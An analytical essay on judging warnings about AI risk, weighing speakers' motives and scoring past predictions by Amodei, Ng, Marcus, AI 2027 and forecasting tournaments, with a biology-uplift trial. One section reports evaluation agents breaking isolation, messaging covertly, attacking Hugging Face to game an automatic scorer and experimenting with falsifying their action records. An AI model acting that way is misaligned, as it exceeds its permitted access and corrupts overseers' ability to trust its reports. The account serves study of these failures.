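An example shows how much a motive should reduce the weight of testimony. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real, and an engineer then raises the alarm. She would do so 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Her warning is therefore eight times as likely if the danger is real, and the listener's estimate should rise to about 30%. Now suppose that the alarm brings her company customers, and that she would raise it 60% of the time even if there were no danger. The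 estimate should then rise only to about 6.6%. Her motive has made the warning almost worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 5%. People who discover that a warning was profitable often wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fear. It would be the same mistake to conclude that AI is deadly because Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, says it is not.

One way around the problem is to check whether people without a financial interest say the same thing, and many do. Turing, Wiener and Good raised the fear of losing control before there was an AI industry, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's prophecies. These examples count heavily against his claim that the industry imposed the story, although companies may well have amplified it. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. None of these people had an AI model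 to sell, though none was wholly disinterested, since authors sell books and safety researchers need grants.

Some sceptics are independent too. Pinker, Narayanan and Bender also sell books, but none of them depends on a frontier developer for a living. Since both sides include independent people, finding that someone profits from one position can't show which is right.

Some heads of AI companies were concerned about AI risk before they had AI products to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, while working at Google, five years before Anthropic was founded. Musk funded safety research before he co-founded OpenAI. These three therefore probably did not invent their fear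 to sell chatbots, though they could have exaggerated it later. There is also a selection effect. People who expected AI to become enormously powerful were more likely than others to start AI companies, so the heads of those companies probably believe in its power more than the average expert does.

Yann LeCun likewise expressed scepticism about AI risk while Meta employed him and has kept to it since leaving, although he now runs his own AI company. Andreessen had money in AI when he published his reassurances in 2023, so his record does less to counter suspicions of self-interest.

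Statements deserve more weight when they could cost the speaker money. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, against the wishes of the company's president. Stricter laws might reduce the value of these employees' shares, so greed is a poor explanation for their gifts. They may still have a smaller personal interest in the outcome. Transformer found that many of the largest donors at AI companies seemed to work on safety, and safety jobs become more important when more people share the donors' concern.

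## How earlier warnings and dismissals have turned out

Someone who can't judge a speaker's motives can look at how the speaker's past predictions turned out. People on both sides of the dispute over AI risk have made predictions about the near future, and many of these can now be checked.

### What a track record can show

No one would be left to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, and each year that passes safely is only weak evidence against such a prediction. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at over 10% in the ten years to 2036. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If humanity survives to 2036, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because a 10% risk would still leave a 90% chance of survival.

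Claims about what AI will be able to do by a certain date are much easier to check. The case for early concern depends partly on AI improving fast, so a forecaster who keeps misjudging that speed deserves less trust on how much time is left. But someone can forecast AI's abilities well and still be wrong about whether they will lead to disaster.

The first four rows of the table are warnings and the last three are dismissals.

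| Speaker | Date | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2019 | Held back most of GPT-2 "due to concerns about the larger models being misused" | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Too early |
| Signatories of the pause letter | March 2023 | Companies are racing to build minds that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" | No catastrophe; in 2026 some agents acted beyond their developers' control | No dated prediction to score; the description has held up |
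| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in "three to six months" | About half of Anthropic's merged code after seven months, over 80% after fourteen | Too early |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast so far |
| Andrew Ng | 2015 | AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands" | AI misbehaviour gave researchers real cases to study about ten years later | Impossible to score yet, but has aged badly |
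| Gary Marcus | March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | Models improved greatly but stayed unreliable | Wrong about progress, partly right about reliability |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | A 2.3% chance of the AI result that came in July 2025, gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached that standard | Far too slow |

### Warnings that came early

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version. VentureBeat reported that the company feared malicious users would use the larger versions to automate the production of fake material. OpenAI then released those versions in stages over nine months. Oren Etzioni, who had commissioned the 2016 survey on superintelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". When OpenAI released the full model in November,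 it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

In a follow-up that August, however, OpenAI correctly predicted that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". It has since banned users for running scams and propaganda with its later models. The mistake about GPT-2 also did very little harm, because researchers only had to wait nine months for the full model. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, valued the delay partly as practice, because he thought AI developers would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research.

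The people who signed the 2023 pause letter gave no date for a disaster and expressed most of their fears as questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. Critics still sometimes treat the letter as a failed prediction. They can fairly say that companies released the next few generations of models, more powerful than GPT-4, without a pause or a catastrophe. But that is weak evidence about whether the signatories were right to fear what might come later.

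Amodei made a far more specific prediction, about computer code, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, checked the prediction seven months later in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared code base, though a few teams had reached 90%. Amodei had meanwhile said that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified the remark. Greenblatt was more concerned about this reluctance to admit a mistake than about the mistake. He still took the danger of AI seriously, and put the chance of AI systems taking over the world within ten years at about 20%.

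In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, claimed that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI, Fortune (2026) reported. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the official figure for May at "more than 80%". The difference supports Greenblatt's advice to trust the company's precise published figures over its executives' remarks.

Amodei's prediction looks even worse if he meant everybody's code. Fortune put AI's share at about 30% of the code at Microsoft and 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The technology blogger John Gruber had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he decided that Amodei had mainly oversimplified. The share of code is also a poor measure of AI's effect. Greenblatt guessed that a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would get less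 than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it is a story. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a co-author said they had made it as plausible as they could for something so detailed, and had set its timeline close to what Kokotajlo's median forecast was when they began writing. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so the overall pace of its events is a fairer test than any one scene.

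The AI Futures Project graded the predictions in its own story, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, by contrast, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The race between American companies was closer than in the story, where the leader was three to nine months ahead.

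The overall figure of about 65% is the average across prediction categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those were about computing power, which the graders considered less informative. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the story's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They wrote the forecast themselves and so have an interest in grading it leniently, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

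### Dismissals that aged badly

Andrew Ng made the best-known dismissal of the 2010s while he was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His main point was that he couldn't see how anyone could work productively on a problem so far away. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, and that he didn't object to other people forming a committee on the subject but didn't want to be on it.

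Ng thought human-level AI was remote because it would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs trained on nearly all the existing texts in both English and Chinese still translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction as much. Two years later, Google researchers published such an algorithm, the transformer, and tested it on translation. Almost all of today's language models use it. Ng was right that the field lacked an important idea, but that didn't show how long the idea would take to find.

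Marcus's essay of March 2022 was more careful than its title. He argued that making models bigger would not make them reliable or give them real understanding, and that developers should combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. A narrower claim, that growth in the size of training runs has slowed, may be partly true. The AI Futures Project guesses that by early 2026 no leading company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. But models kept improving by other means, so the slower growth of training runs did not mean that progress had ended.

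The best evidence on dismissals comes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists, unlike Ng and Marcus, gave probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
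|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four results together about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the difference, because all four results depended on AI improving quickly, so someone who misjudged that once would have been wrong four times. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but they had no general bias against new technology, since they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

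Forecasters have since become less cautious. In a survey about 2025, participants predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by half. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of the survey. Its author doubts that forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of one year's overestimates.

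### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an attack by AI agents gave both sides something more serious than test scores to argue about. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face and obtained data from it. The attack died down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

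The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents looked for a way to get a pass from the automatic scorer anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He also notes that OpenAI admitted agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

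This is strong evidence that AI systems, including large groups of them, can act well beyond their instructions. It supports the first step of the argument for extinction risk, which is that a system may pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. The evidence for a survival instinct is weaker. Some agents deliberately sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the rest, which an agent bent on preserving itself would not do. Their behaviour is closer to that of Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off only because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

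The attack is not evidence that the agents wanted to hurt anybody, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they could have caused human extinction. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test may be dangerous, but it is still far from being able to defeat every attempt to stop it. The Decoder lists questions that METR thinks investigations of such incidents should answer, including which part of the training led to the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was surprised by the attack and called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The investigator studies these risks for a living, so this surprise suggests that even worried researchers hadn't foreseen the attack in detail.

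The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

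Anthropic's agents had also attacked real organisations, and another OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions in September. Two companies with different models and staff had similar failures within months, so a single careless team can't explain them all.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best experiment on biological weapons offers some reassurance. Many warnings are based on the assumption that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this assumption with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants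 had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks without human help. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, so the trial found no significant benefit. But with only nine successes in total, the comparison is imprecise. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

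Secondary measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked in four of the tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI rated its help lower at the end than in the second week.

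The trial therefore counts against the claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn novices into competent virologists, even though such models outscored experts on written biology tests. It doesn't cover trained biologists, who might get more out of a model because they can spot its mistakes. The models were also more than a year old by autumn 2026, so a government should repeat the trial before basing policy on its result.

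The study by Hong and colleagues casts doubt on one of the grades that *AI 2027* received. In the story, the leading model of late 2025 could offer substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The AI Futures Project judged that this seemed on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their own danger ratings for biology. But companies can raise such ratings as a precaution. The study measured how much help people actually got, and its results make the grade look generous, at least for novices.

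### Who has had to revise more

People who played down AI's future abilities have had to change their views more than people who expected a great deal. Steven Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models. Between 2022 and 2024, the median date that AI Impacts' respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence became 18 years earlier. By contrast, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that expected slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, reports that both men moved towards its later dates during 2025 and then returned to earlier ones at the beginning of 2026.

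An error of a few months matters more in a short forecast than in a long one. Amodei was wrong by months, but he had allowed only three to six, and after fourteen months Anthropic was still not claiming 90%. Anyone who had planned hiring around his forecast would have made a costly mistake.

The people who gave warnings have more to correct in their predictions of harm. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years. Scott Alexander, his later co-author, celebrates its accuracy in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but lists three exceptions. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, while the rise in AI propaganda that he expected "failed to materialize". In these cases he underestimated the technology and overestimated the damage. OpenAI also overestimated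 the harm from GPT-2, as did people who expected the models of 2025 to help novices greatly with viruses. New abilities take time to cause harm, because somebody has to want to misuse them and then overcome the practical obstacles.

None of this shows who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, specialists were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and their beliefs about long-term risks.

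### The charge of crying wolf

Opponents of regulation often argue that people who warn about AI have been wrong too often to deserve a hearing. Jared Whitley made this argument against Amodei in a November 2026 column for Townhall, a conservative news site. He writes that Amodei predicted in 2024 that superintelligent systems could arrive as early as 2025, then later pushed the date back by three years, and that Amodei was also wrong about code. Whitley compares the warnings to the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000.

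Some of these examples are weaker than others. By Whitley's own account, Amodei said only that such systems "could plausibly" arrive by 2025. For code, Whitley relies on Greenblatt's year-old estimate of 50% and leaves out Anthropic's later figure of over 80%. He also dismisses Amodei's warning that AI models could soon copy themselves across the internet, on the grounds that this doesn't appear to be happening, although Amodei had given the warning that same month. But Whitley is right that Amodei's dates have slipped, and that is a reason for caution when Amodei names another.

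The usual defence of an apparent false alarm is that people prevented the harm by acting on the warning. Programmers spent years repairing old software before 2000, and the lack of chaos afterwards made their work seem unnecessary. But Italy prepared much less thoroughly than the United States and also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the American spending was excessive. The signatories of the AI pause letter can't credit a pause with preventing disaster, because no leading company paused.

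A second reply is that some warnings are premature rather than false. This describes the GPT-2 warning fairly well, since OpenAI predicted that larger models would bring more misuse. However, people can defend any failed warning this way if it gave no date. Amodei and Kokotajlo deserve some credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong.

False alarms can be worth accepting when the danger is great enough. If a disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as the precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%, even though up to 99 in every hundred alarms could prove unnecessary. This threshold rises with the harm the precaution itself does, which was small for OpenAI's nine-month delay but would be large for a worldwide halt to AI development.

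It also assumes that people will keep responding. Gary Marcus, who doubts that current models are close to human-level intelligence, fears that people won't. He warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when such intelligence arrives. He thinks exaggerated claims have already done damage by persuading governments to use unreliable AI in war.

So far the public has not stopped listening to such warnings. Lichtenberg counts at least four similar warnings by more senior people since 2023, yet Coxon's drew the largest audience. Coxon's deadline had not yet arrived, so nobody could count his warning as a failed prediction.
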